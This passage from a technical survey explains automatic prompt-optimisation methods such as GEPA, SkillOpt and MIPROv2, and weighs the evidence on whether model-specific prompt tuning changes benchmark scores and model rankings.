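MIPROv2, a later DSPy optimiser, searches over instructions and demonstrations together. In the "heavy" setting that Agrawal and colleagues used, it prepares 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of bootstrapped demonstrations, which gives 324 combinations for a system with one model call. A system with two calls, each with its own 18 instructions and 18 demonstration sets, would have about 105,000, far too many to try. MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian optimisation with a tree-structured Parzen estimator. This method divides the combinations tried so far into a good group and a bad group, estimates how often each choice occurs in each, and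 next tries choices that are relatively more common in the good group.

Demonstrations make prompts long, particularly when each one includes retrieved passages. Agrawal and colleagues found that the instruction-only prompts from their own method were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's and usually scored higher.

### Written criticism as feedback

The proposing model can see from a score of 0 that a template failed on an item, but not why. ProTeGi, which Pryzant and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to explain what in the prompt caused a batch of errors and then rewrite the prompt accordingly. It uses beam search, keeping several of the best prompts at each step. TextGrad extends the idea to systems with many parts by passing criticism backwards from the final output to each earlier step.

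The developers of these methods call the criticism a "textual gradient", by analogy with how neural networks learn. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) spell out the analogy in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. Here θ is the prompt, ŷ is the model's answer and L is the evaluation of that answer.

| Request to the language model | Counterpart in gradient descent |
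|---|---|
| How could the answer change to get a better evaluation? | ∂L/∂ŷ |
| How could the prompt change to produce such an answer? | ∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ)(∂L/∂ŷ) |
| Rewrite the prompt using this advice. | θ′ = θ − α ∂L/∂θ |

The text version has no equivalent of the step size α, because nothing in the last request controls how much of the prompt the model rewrites.

### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also uses written feedback. Its reflection model reads the full trace of a run, including the reasoning, any tool calls, and messages such as compiler errors or a list of documents the system failed to find. From this it writes a new instruction for one part of the system. The optimiser then runs the old and new versions on the same small batch of training items. If the new version scores higher, the optimiser scores it on every probe item and adds it to a pool of candidates. Otherwise,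 the optimiser discards it.

GEPA chooses which candidate template to revise using scores on individual probe items, so it doesn't always pick the one with the best average. It records which candidates scored highest on each item, then removes any candidate that another dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every item and better on at least one. It picks from the rest at random, with a probability proportional to the number of items on which each candidate is among the best. This is meant to keep a template that handles an unusual kind of question even if its average is mediocre.

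This example again uses the yes-or-no questions about short passages, with "Read the passage and answer the question." as the seed prompt. The numbers are invented, and the probe split has only six items so that the scores fit in a table. The pool already contains the seed (A) and one revision (B).

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
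| A (seed) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C (new) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Before C exists, A has the top score on items 1, 2 and 5, and B has the top score on items 1, 3, 4 and 6 (they tie on item 1). GEPA therefore picks A as the parent with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7. In this example, it picks A.

The optimiser runs candidate A on three training items, and the model answers one correctly. In one of the two failures, the passage is about a museum's opening hours and the question is "Does the museum have a café?" The passage doesn't mention a café and the reference answer is "no", but the model replies "The passage does not say." The feedback contains the expected answer and a note that the reply was neither "yes" nor "no". After reading all three traces, the reflection model writes candidate C: "Read the passage and answer with only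 yes or no. If the passage does not mention the matter, answer no."

C gets all three training items right, compared with one for A, so it goes on to the probe split, where it scores 5 out of 6. C now dominates A, since it solves everything A solves and two more items. B remains a candidate because it alone solves item 3. In the next round, GEPA would pick C with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9. If the budget ran out now, GEPA would return C, which has the highest average.

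If C had solved only one of the three training items, GEPA would have rejected it without running it on the probe split. A rejection here uses six rollouts and an acceptance uses twelve, and each also uses one call to the reflection model. With 300 probe items, an acceptance would use 306 rollouts and a rejection would still use six. This early check saves a lot of computation, but with only three items GEPA can easily reject a good revision or accept a bad one.

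In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) recorded a search of this kind on competition mathematics, using the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their score combined correctness, proper formatting and the absence of failed calls. The seed prompt scored 0.859 on 100 probe items. The first revision contained instructions to output only the final answer in a box and to prefer exact values to decimals, and it scored 0.868. A revision of that prompt added a rule for multiple-choice answers, scored 0.919 and became the final prompt. Two further proposals failed on their training batches. Another scored 0.912 and stayed in the pool because it was among the best on some items.

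On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the GEPA search for another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, returned the one-line seed unchanged.

In tests with Qwen3 8B on four tasks, Agrawal and colleagues found that choosing candidates to revise from the Pareto pool gave about twice the average improvement of always revising the top candidate. In the search they illustrate, the optimiser that revised only the top candidate found one improvement early, then used the rest of its budget trying unsuccessfully to refine it.

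### Bounded edits to a skill document

Many agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) now load written "skills". According to *Synapse* (2026), a skill document describes which steps an agent should follow, when they apply, what to check and how to return an answer. One public directory listed about 1.5 million skills in October 2026. In an evaluation, a skill works as part of the template because the same text accompanies every item.

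SkillOpt, the method of Yang and colleagues, improves a skill through small edits. Each step has four stages:

1. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks, 40 by default, with the current skill.
2. An optimiser model studies failures and successes in separate small groups and proposes passages to add, delete or replace.
3. The optimiser model merges and ranks the proposals, then applies only the top few. The limit starts at four edits and falls to two.
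4. The agent attempts every task in the probe split with the edited skill. SkillOpt accepts the new version only if its score is strictly higher than the current one, so a tie counts as a rejection.

SkillOpt also keeps a list of recently rejected edits so the optimiser model can avoid proposing them again. After each pass through the training data, it compares the old and new skills on the same tasks and writes longer-term advice into a protected part of the document. This advice must also pass the probe test.

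SkillOpt runs every edited version on the probe split, whereas GEPA discards most bad revisions after a few training items. Few of SkillOpt's versions pass. Yang and colleagues report that each of six searches with GPT-5.5 accepted one to four updates and produced a final skill of 379 to 1,995 tokens.

Yang and colleagues report headline test scores for GPT-5.5 of 87.3, 80.7 and 66.9 on three of the benchmarks. In a separate comparison of optimiser settings, the default settings scored 87.1, 77.5 and 61.3, and the headline scores match runs with other settings. If they chose the settings for each benchmark by test score, part of the reported gain comes from that choice.

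Related optimisers vary the same scheme. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) lists one that adapts the size of its edits and another that searches for skills with both a high pass rate and a low running cost. *TeleTune* (2026) instructs its optimiser model to include an example copied from a training case in every added or replacement passage. Training items then appear word for word in the finished template, so any overlap between the training and test splits would put test answers into the prompt.

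### Do textual gradients behave like gradients?

SkillOpt's developers call the limit on edits a "learning rate" and compare the longer-term advice to momentum, another idea from neural network training. In December 2025, Melcer and colleagues tested whether this kind of analogy explains how prompt optimisers improve prompts.

One study ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. Each prompt search used 30 training items, three at each of ten steps. In some searches, every correct answer in the training data was replaced with a wrong one. If the criticism used to revise the prompt worked like a gradient, the wrong answers should have pushed the prompt in the wrong direction. Yet test accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the twelve comparisons between correct and wrong labels. Removing the answers altogether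 reduced accuracy on the liar puzzles, but not on the other two tasks.

Two other predictions also failed. Accuracy on the training items was about the same after ten passes through them as after one, whereas a network that trains for long enough on a few examples normally memorises them. Searches with wrong labels never led the model to give the wrong answers. Replacing the three requests of the gradient procedure with a single request for a better prompt made little difference, except on the liar puzzles, where the three-request version did better in one of two settings.

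Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly learns general advice, such as following the answer format, reasoning step by step, or keeping answers short enough to fit a length limit. A wrong reference answer does little to change such advice. The feedback still helped on the liar puzzles and the arithmetic, where searches that used it did better than asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any training items.

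One of the best prompts found for the liar puzzles included an instruction never to accept "unknown" as an answer, because the puzzles always have definite solutions. In fact some do not, and the instruction came from a critic model's mistake about one puzzle. This false criticism still improved accuracy, because "unknown" was rarely the right answer and the model gave it too often.

Melcer and colleagues tested how much the probe split helps. In "naive" selection, each new prompt replaces the old one. In "validated" selection, the optimiser writes several prompts per step, scores them on 50 probe items, and replaces the old prompt only if the best new one scores higher. Across 24 comparisons, validated selection brought no significant improvement. This is weak evidence against it, because with only five validated searches per configuration, each comparison had an 18 percent chance of detecting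 even a large effect.

A larger follow-up produced clearer results for one configuration, the liar puzzles with a critic model that graded answers from 0 to 100. Melcer and colleagues ran 40 naive searches, and 15 validated searches for each number of new prompts per step from one to five. Validated selection was significantly better than naive selection with five new prompts per step, but not with one, where the probe split can only block a bad revision. The benefit in this setting therefore seems to come mainly from having more candidates to choose from.

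All these experiments used one model and one implementation, so they don't show how much the probe tests in GEPA or SkillOpt contribute. Yang and colleagues' main component tests don't show this for SkillOpt either, because they vary the edit limit, the list of rejected edits and the longer-term advice but keep the probe test in place. Giummarra and colleagues saw the probe test fail on HotpotQA. With Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt accepted one edit out of 20, which raised the score on 100 probe items by 15.6 points, but the resulting skill scored 3.2 points below the one-line baseline prompt on 500 test items.

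### What a search costs

The table gives the labelled items that each search used, leaving out the test split, and the amount of computation.

| Search | Labelled items | Computation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO on GSM8K | About 260 | Up to 1,600 instructions, each scored on every item | *Large Language Models as Optimizers* |
| GEPA on six tasks, Qwen3 8B | 90 to 450 per task | 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per task | Agrawal and colleagues |
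| GEPA on two tasks, local models | 250 per task | 430 to 1,220 rollouts, 6 to 13 hours | Giummarra and colleagues |
| SkillOpt on two tasks, local models | 200 to 250 per task | 20 candidate edits, 15 to 40 hours | Giummarra and colleagues |
| SkillOpt on six benchmarks, GPT-5.5 | As few as 179 on one benchmark | 21 to 214 million tokens per benchmark | Yang and colleagues |

A full OPRO search on GSM8K would make about 420,000 scoring calls if all 1,600 instructions were different. GEPA needs far fewer rollouts, but one rollout can involve several model calls. The system for HoVer, a fact-checking task, has four parts that call a model, so its 7,051 rollouts amount to roughly 28,000 calls. The times that Giummarra and colleagues report are long partly because they ran the models on laptops.

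Searches with a cheap model cost little. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA searches and $76 on MIPROv2 searches for all six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. Zehle and colleagues limited each of their searches to a million tokens, which cost less than $0.15 with the open model Gemma 3 27B. SkillOpt's largest search used more than 200 times as many tokens with a much more expensive model.

An evaluator who tunes a template separately for each model has to run a search for every model on every task, so comparing ten models on six tasks takes 60 searches. A shortage of labelled items can be a bigger constraint than the number of searches. AIME, a mathematics competition, supplies only 30 problems a year, so Agrawal and colleagues had to use problems from three earlier years to get 45 training and 45 probe items.

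GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score candidates on the probe split. It needed between 79 and 737 rollouts on training items to reach its best prompts. To save computation, Agrawal and colleagues suggest scoring candidates on a smaller probe split or on a changing subset of it, but using fewer items per score would give chance more influence over which template is chosen.

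## How hand-written and automatic templates compare in scores and rankings

Automatic prompt searches that start from a one-line instruction sometimes raise scores by five points or more. The gain is usually smaller, and sometimes zero, when the hand-written prompt already asks for reasoning and states the answer format. Tuning also changes how models rank, although many of the reported changes involve models whose scores were already too close to separate.

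### Asking for reasoning, or searching for a prompt

Aali and colleagues combined DSPy's prompting methods with HELM's scoring. They ran six models on three general benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K) and four medical ones, each with 308 to 1,000 test items.

The comparison covered five prompting methods. The first was HELM's own instruction, with no demonstrations and no request for reasoning. The second put that instruction into DSPy's structured layout, and the third added a request to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The other two used the optimisers BFRS and MIPROv2, which kept the request for reasoning and added up to three demonstrations. Both optimisers selected prompts using probe splits of 35 to 100 items and no test items.

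The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| | HELM instruction | DSPy layout | Layout and reasoning | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
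| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| Mean | 60.5 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 66.2 |

Asking the model to reason accounts for most of the improvement, raising the mean from 61.4 to 66.2 percent. The two optimisers together average 66.3 percent. The only reasoning model of the six, o3 Mini, scored half a point lower when asked to reason.

Aali and colleagues isolated this effect on MedCalc-Bench, where the model calculates a value from a patient's notes. They compared prompts with and without the request, keeping the instructions and demonstrations the same. GPT-4o averaged 19.9 percent without the request and 26.8 percent with it, and Qwen3 4B went from 8.7 to 21.7 percent.

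A person can add that request in one sentence, without any labelled items. The resulting prompt adds 164 tokens to each query compared with HELM's instruction, whereas MIPROv2's prompts add 1,816 on average, mostly because of the demonstrations. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the difference is about 1.65 million input tokens per model.

Optimisers raised scores in some cases and lowered them in others. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, Qwen3 4B rose from 65.4 to 75.3 percent with the reasoning request and to 78.8 percent with MIPROv2. But on MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5 percent with MIPROv2, compared with 64.7 under HELM's instruction and 68.5 with the reasoning request. The probe split for that benchmark had only 35 items, which may explain why MIPROv2 chose a poor prompt. Aali and colleagues also tried GEPA on MMLU-Pro. It averaged 69.6 percent across the six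 models, compared with 65.2 for HELM's instruction and 72.3 for the plain reasoning prompt.

### What "best-performing prompt" means

In their summary, Aali and colleagues report that under the "best-performing prompt", average accuracy rose by 6 percent and the ranking of models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Their tables show that this prompt is the one with the highest test score. They chose it separately for each model and, for the rankings, for each benchmark as well. For example, o3 Mini's best average, 73.2, comes from the structured layout without a reasoning request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best, 69.8, comes from MIPROv2.

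Taken alone, each score in the table is a fair test score for its method. But picking the method with the highest score means using the test items to choose it, and the maximum of several noisy scores tends to be too high. An evaluator who had to choose a method before seeing the test results couldn't count on reaching that score.

Using any one of the three reasoning-based methods for every model would have given an average gain of 5.6 to 6.0 points, close to the 6.1 points for the best of all methods.

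Moving every model from one shared prompt to another, the reasoning prompt, is enough to reorder them on the same five benchmarks, so the ranking changes don't depend on picking the highest score either. For the same reason, the five changed rankings aren't evidence that each model needs its own prompt.

Individual comparisons are less reliable. Under the best-performing prompts, Qwen3 4B beats Llama 3.3 70B, a model about eighteen times larger, by 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro, 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.2 on MedCalc-Bench. The 95 percent intervals on these scores are roughly two to three points either way, and they cover only the choice of test items, not variation between searches, because each search ran once. Switching both models from the plain reasoning prompt to BFRS moves the lead from Llama to Qwen on all three benchmarks.

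The evaluator can avoid the problem by using the probe split to choose a method for each model, then reporting that method's test score, whatever it is.

### A minimal prompt, a manual prompt and two optimisers

HELM's instruction is generic, so the study above doesn't show how an optimiser compares with a person who has tried to write a good prompt for the task. Giummarra and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, which both reason before answering, with a one-line prompt, the best GEPA prompt, the best SkillOpt skill, and a prompt that a person wrote using standard prompt-engineering practice. Both optimisers started from minimal text.

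The table gives test scores in percent. The MATH-500 score is the share of exactly matching answers on 250 competition problems. The HotpotQA score is the F1 score on 500 items. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer and penalises extra words.

| | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Manual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
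| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

On HotpotQA, the manual prompt scored more than two points below the one-line prompt with both models, and both differences were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests. On MATH-500, it scored two points above the one-line prompt with DeepSeek and four points above it with Qwen, but only the Qwen difference was significant by the same standard. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, GEPA scored higher than the manual prompt and SkillOpt scored lower.

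However, the two prompts did not receive equal effort, because the manual prompt was tested as written while GEPA could use hundreds of rollouts to improve its prompt. A person who had first tried the manual prompt on the probe items might have noticed that HotpotQA rewards very short answers. SkillOpt's accepted edit for DeepSeek instead called for longer answers with attached qualifiers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" rather than "8,211".

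GEPA's gains on MATH-500 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For DeepSeek, Giummarra and colleagues examined every item whose result changed. Switching from the one-line prompt to the GEPA prompt made 18 items correct and 4 incorrect. In 12 of the 18, the model had used up its token limit under the one-line prompt without producing a visible answer. In the other 6, it had given an answer equivalent to the correct one but in a form that the scorer rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. Giummarra and colleagues found no case where the GEPA prompt corrected demonstrably wrong mathematics. They published no similar breakdown for Qwen, which gained 22 items and lost 3.

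The entire Qwen procedure was run twice. In the first run, SkillOpt scored 86.4 on MATH-500 and GEPA 85.2. In the second, which the table shows, SkillOpt again scored 86.4 but GEPA scored 90.4. Between 24 and 40 of the 250 calls failed in each condition of the first run, compared with one to nine in the second, so the server accounts for some of the change. The searches also found different prompts in the two runs. One run of each optimiser is not enough to say which is better.

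Before the main study, Giummarra and colleagues ran a pilot on HotpotQA in which two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, started from a hand-tuned prompt. GEPA ran for almost ten hours and 1,290 evaluations, then returned the prompt it had started from. SkillOpt ran for over eleven hours and rejected all 20 of its proposed edits. Because this left little to study, the researchers switched to minimal starting prompts.

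That was a reasonable design choice, but gains over one line of text in the main results don't show that a search would improve a prompt someone has already worked on. The MATH-500 gains are about 3.6 points when measured from the manual prompt, instead of 5.6 and 7.6. Nobody has run the hand-tuned pilot on MATH-500, so we don't know whether GEPA would have improved a careful prompt there.

**Probe gains compared with chance.** For the DeepSeek searches, Giummarra and colleagues estimated the gain a search would show if no candidate were truly better than the seed. They took the difference between the chosen prompt and the seed on each probe item and shifted these differences so that they averaged zero. They then flipped the signs at random to simulate as many candidates as the real search had scored, kept the best one, and repeated this 20,000 times. All figures are in points.

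| Search with DeepSeek | Gain on probe items | Median gain by chance | 95th percentile by chance | Change on test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | +1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | +0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | +6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | +6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |

Only GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was larger than chance would plausibly produce, and only that gain carried over to the test items. SkillOpt gained the same six points on MATH-500, but it had scored 20 candidates on 50 items, whereas GEPA had scored three on 100. Trying more candidates on fewer items makes a gain of that size more likely to occur by chance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of test items, similarly reports that the best of 36 prompts gained less than chance would give.

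The simulation's thresholds are rough because it treats candidates as independent, whereas real candidates descend from one another. Even a gain well above the thresholds may not carry over to the test items. SkillOpt's 15.6-point probe gain with Qwen on HotpotQA was far above every threshold in the table, but it did not carry over. The search started from 62.0 on the probe items, about 20 points below the one-line prompt's score on the test items, so the accepted edit may have repaired a weak starting point without improving on the one-line prompt.

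### Where a search gains a lot and where it gains little

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) found no benefit from an optimiser on average. The study tested GPT-4o-mini on six datasets, from elementary mathematics to fact checking, with 200 test items each. The optimiser rewrote the instruction for up to three rounds, using half of its examples to find errors and half to choose between revisions.

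| Method | Average accuracy with 100, 200 and 300 examples |
|---|---|
| Hand-written instruction only | 74.5 (uses no examples) |
| All the examples placed in the prompt | 76.9, 77.8, 76.9 |
| The five most similar examples, retrieved for each question | 75.8, 77.3, 78.3 |
| Optimised instruction | 74.1, 74.3, 74.0 |

Labelled examples were more useful as demonstrations than as data for a prompt search. However, the hand-written instructions told the model to answer without explanation, and the optimiser was instructed to preserve the output format, so it had little chance of finding the request for reasoning that made the difference in the HELM study. The search was also short, at three rounds.

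Krazius and colleagues report no significant difference between the best configurations. They compared only the highest and second-highest scores on each dataset, which often came from two settings of the same method. They didn't test larger gaps, such as the one on elementary mathematics between the plain instruction (54.5 percent) and retrieved examples (66.0 percent).

The improvement from automatic optimisation also depends on the size of the model. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, applied three optimisers to DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on two classification tasks, a summarisation task and a sentence-simplification task. Average improvements were about 1 to 2 percent. They then ran one of the optimisers, EvoPrompt, on a family of smaller models. On SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of film reviews on a five-step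 scale, the improvement was 12 percent for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 5.9 percent with 72 billion, and 1.1 percent for DeepSeek V3 with 671 billion.

These are relative improvements. DeepSeek V3 went from 56.0 to 56.6 percent, or three more correct answers out of 500. Many of the optimised prompts differed from the original only in synonyms and small clarifications, such as calling the text a "news article". The smaller models may have needed these clarifications more. DeepSeek V3 also comes from a different family, so the last step of the trend could be due to something other than size. The study included no reasoning models.

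Current models show the same pattern on some tasks. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-flash on financial analysis, contract extraction and mathematics, using an unoptimised prompt, a hand-written one and one found by automatic search. On each task, the three scores were within about a quarter of a point of one another, though the test splits had only 20 items. With GPT-6, the optimiser GEPA raised the score on the financial task by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of that gain to GEPA working out the judge's scoring rules from the judge's feedback.

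On HotpotQA, the gain from optimising a prompt seems to depend on what the model already does. The preregistered study *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad raised exact-match accuracy by 21 to 34 points. The optimised prompts led the model to reason before answering. The same kind of search gained nothing on this dataset with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, probably because they reason without being prompted to.

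The optimised prompts also made replies longer, which the target score did not take into account. The original prompt required a reply in JSON, a structured data format, and the optimised prompts led the model to write free text before the JSON. With a limit of 200 tokens, between 14 and 47 percent of replies were cut off before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens eliminated those failures and increased accuracy further.

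Automatic search can clearly beat hand-written prompts when the task follows conventions that the prompt's author didn't write down. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes automatic evaluators meant to reproduce the judgements of a company's human specialists. On one evaluation task, the hand-written prompt reached 58.1 percent accuracy and GEPA's prompt reached 73.0 percent. On another, the hand-written prompt scored 68.9 percent, which was worse than always giving the most common verdict, and GEPA's prompt scored 88.9 percent. Labelled examples contain information about the specialists' standards that a general instruction to judge quality lacks.

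*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tested its optimised prompt on 500 tasks whose topics had not appeared during optimisation. The average reward rose from 0.702 with the seed prompt to 0.781 with the optimised one. The reward rose on 287 tasks and fell on 147. The result doesn't show how much a person could have improved the seed prompt by revising it.

### The case for tuning each model before comparing them

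If a good prompt helps some models more than others, a comparison under one prompt may favour the wrong model. Sadjoli and colleagues, who work at the software company SAP and at Stanford, made this argument at a conference in July 2025. It has four premises, the last of which they leave implicit:

1. A company that adopts a model for an application will fit the prompt to that model.
2. Models differ in how much a fitted prompt helps them.
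3. The differences are large enough to change which model comes first.
4. Running the same optimiser on every model gives a fair estimate of what each one can reach.

It follows that the company should optimise the prompt for each model before choosing between them.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 53 deployed agent systems and found automatic prompt optimisers in only 9 percent, although Sadjoli and colleagues call prompt optimisation common industry practice. People had written the prompts by hand in 34 percent of the systems and drafted them with a language model's help in another 45 percent. Only one of the 20 teams interviewed for the paper had explored automatic optimisation. Companies do work on their prompts, but a comparison of models would be closer to what most of them do if people, rather than an optimiser, adapted the prompts to each model.

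There is strong evidence that models benefit unequally from optimised prompts. In the HELM study, the gain from the best prompt ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. Sadjoli and colleagues report a more extreme case from an internal SAP task, extracting data from delivery notes. Model B scored 24.6 percent under the original prompt, partly because it returned empty values, and 73.1 percent after optimisation. Model C gained 0.1 points on the same task.

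Sadjoli and colleagues tested five models on three public and five internal datasets. They used TextGrad to optimise the instruction separately for each model, with GPT-4o writing the criticism. They accepted a revision only if it scored higher on up to 100 probe items. They compared the model rankings before and after optimisation using Kendall's tau.

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of models and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs keep their order and D pairs reverse, and no models tie, then

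τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The five models form ten pairs. On GSM8K, five pairs kept their order, four reversed, and one was tied under the original prompt. Adjusted for the tie, tau is (5 − 4)/√(10 × 9), or about 0.11.

| Dataset | Test items | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 |
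| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 500 | −0.11 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 833 | 0.40 |
| Text-to-SQL | 56 | 0.00 |
| Routing of assistant requests | 158 | 0.95 |
| Questions about product documentation | 61 | 0.53 |
| Consultancy questions | 74 | −0.40 |
| Data extraction from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |
| Mean | | 0.23 |

A mean tau of 0.23 corresponds to about six in ten pairs of models keeping their order. Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that optimisation greatly affects rankings. However, tau is very coarse with only five models, so the mean is less informative than it looks. Two unrelated rankings of five models would typically give a tau about 0.4 above or below zero. Even a tau of 0.8 or higher, where at most one pair has reversed, would occur by chance in 5 of the 120 possible orderings.

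A bigger difficulty is that the models' scores were close. Under the original prompt, the five models scored between 80.7 and 85.0 percent on GSM8K, each with a standard error of about two points. Their order could easily have been different on another set of 300 questions, even with the same prompt. To show that tuning caused the reordering, one would need to know how much the ranking changes between two sets of questions under the same prompt.

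Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimisation only once, as they acknowledge. Two of the eight datasets have problems. The 56 test items for Text-to-SQL include the items used for optimisation, and the published score table repeats GSM8K figures in the MMLU rows, so readers can't check the tau for MMLU. Leaving out both datasets changes the mean tau only slightly, to 0.25.

The tuned prompts do separate some models more clearly. On GSM8K, Models A and D scored 83.3 and 81.3 percent with the original prompt, too close to separate. With tuned prompts, A fell to 82.0 percent and D rose to 93.0.

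How much the rankings change also depends on which models are compared. The mean tau between rankings under HELM's instruction and under the best-performing prompts is about 0.75, calculated in the same way from the scores published by Aali and colleagues. Their models ranged from a small open one to some of the strongest available in early 2025, and most pairs were too far apart in score for the change of prompt to reverse their order.

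Stronger evidence comes from repeated searches with recent models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on eight models, usually running each pairing three times, and scored the results on 559 chess puzzles not used in the searches. Four of the models showed no significant gain with any optimiser. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved enough to overtake two models that had started more than five points ahead. The table shows these three models' puzzle accuracy (%) with four of the optimisers. SIMBA is a DSPy optimiser that compares successful and failed runs, then adds rules or demonstrations to the prompt.

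| | Seed prompt | GEPA | BFRS | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 27.0 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | 31.7 (seed kept) | 30.1 | 31.7 (seed kept) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 32.7 |

An optimiser may favour some models over others. In the same table, Flash Lite comes first with BFRS, MIPROv2 or SIMBA, all of which can add worked examples to the prompt, and last with GEPA. An evaluator who followed the advice to tune each model first would have kept the original order by using GEPA for every model, but reversed it by using BFRS.

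A search can also lower a model's score. When Sadjoli and colleagues optimised demonstrations as well as instructions, Model C's GSM8K score fell from 92.7 to 82.3 percent and Model A's OpenbookQA score fell from 97.4 to 85.4 percent. These tuned scores understate what the two models can do. Keeping the original prompt whenever the tuned one does worse on the probe split would have prevented some but not all losses of this kind.

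The argument therefore supports comparing models using the prompts a company would deploy, but not making prompt tuning a standard step. A company that relies on an optimiser should run more than one search per model before treating a small difference as real.

### The case for one shared prompt

The main reason to give every model the same prompt is to make their scores comparable. If each model has its own prompt, the difference between two scores reflects the models, the prompts and luck in the two searches that found those prompts. A shared prompt may suit one model better than another, but readers can see it and test other prompts.

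Using a separate prompt for each model also gives evaluators an incentive to put more effort into the prompts for the model they favour. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen simulated an extreme case on the MTEB leaderboard by giving one model its best prompts and all the others their worst. No contributor to a public leaderboard could do this, but someone comparing several models in a paper or product announcement controls every prompt. Unequal effort is much easier to spot when the models share a prompt.

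Cost is the second reason. A shared template needs one test run per model, whereas Lesort and colleagues needed 141 searches to cover eight models on a single task. Their whole study cost only about $800, because they chose cheap models and a task that software can score. A leaderboard with dozens of benchmarks would have to repeat the searches for each benchmark, find labelled items for every search, and run new searches for each new model.

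The third reason is that most people don't tune prompts for a particular model. HELM's developers left its templates unoptimised for a similar reason. If a model needs a special prompt to do well, its score under an ordinary prompt better reflects the results a casual user will get.

A shared prompt distorts a ranking more when the models' scores are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under three shared prompts that ranged from generic to specific. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14 percent of the gap between the best and worst models. Individual models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, mostly in the middle, where scores were close, but the top and bottom groups remained separate. A shared prompt was therefore enough to sort these models into groups, but not to rank models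 with similar scores reliably.

A shared prompt can still fail badly for a single model. On OpenbookQA, Model A in the SAP study scored 66.4 percent under the shared instruction, 96.8 after tuning, and 97.4 when the shared prompt included demonstrations. The other four models scored 95 or more without tuning. A reader who saw only the ranking under the shared instruction would conclude that Model A lacks basic science knowledge, which its other two scores contradict. Evaluators can catch most such cases without tuning by checking replies for missing or badly formatted answers and by running two or three shared prompts instead of one. Aali and colleagues likewise recommend that public leaderboards report scores under several prompts.

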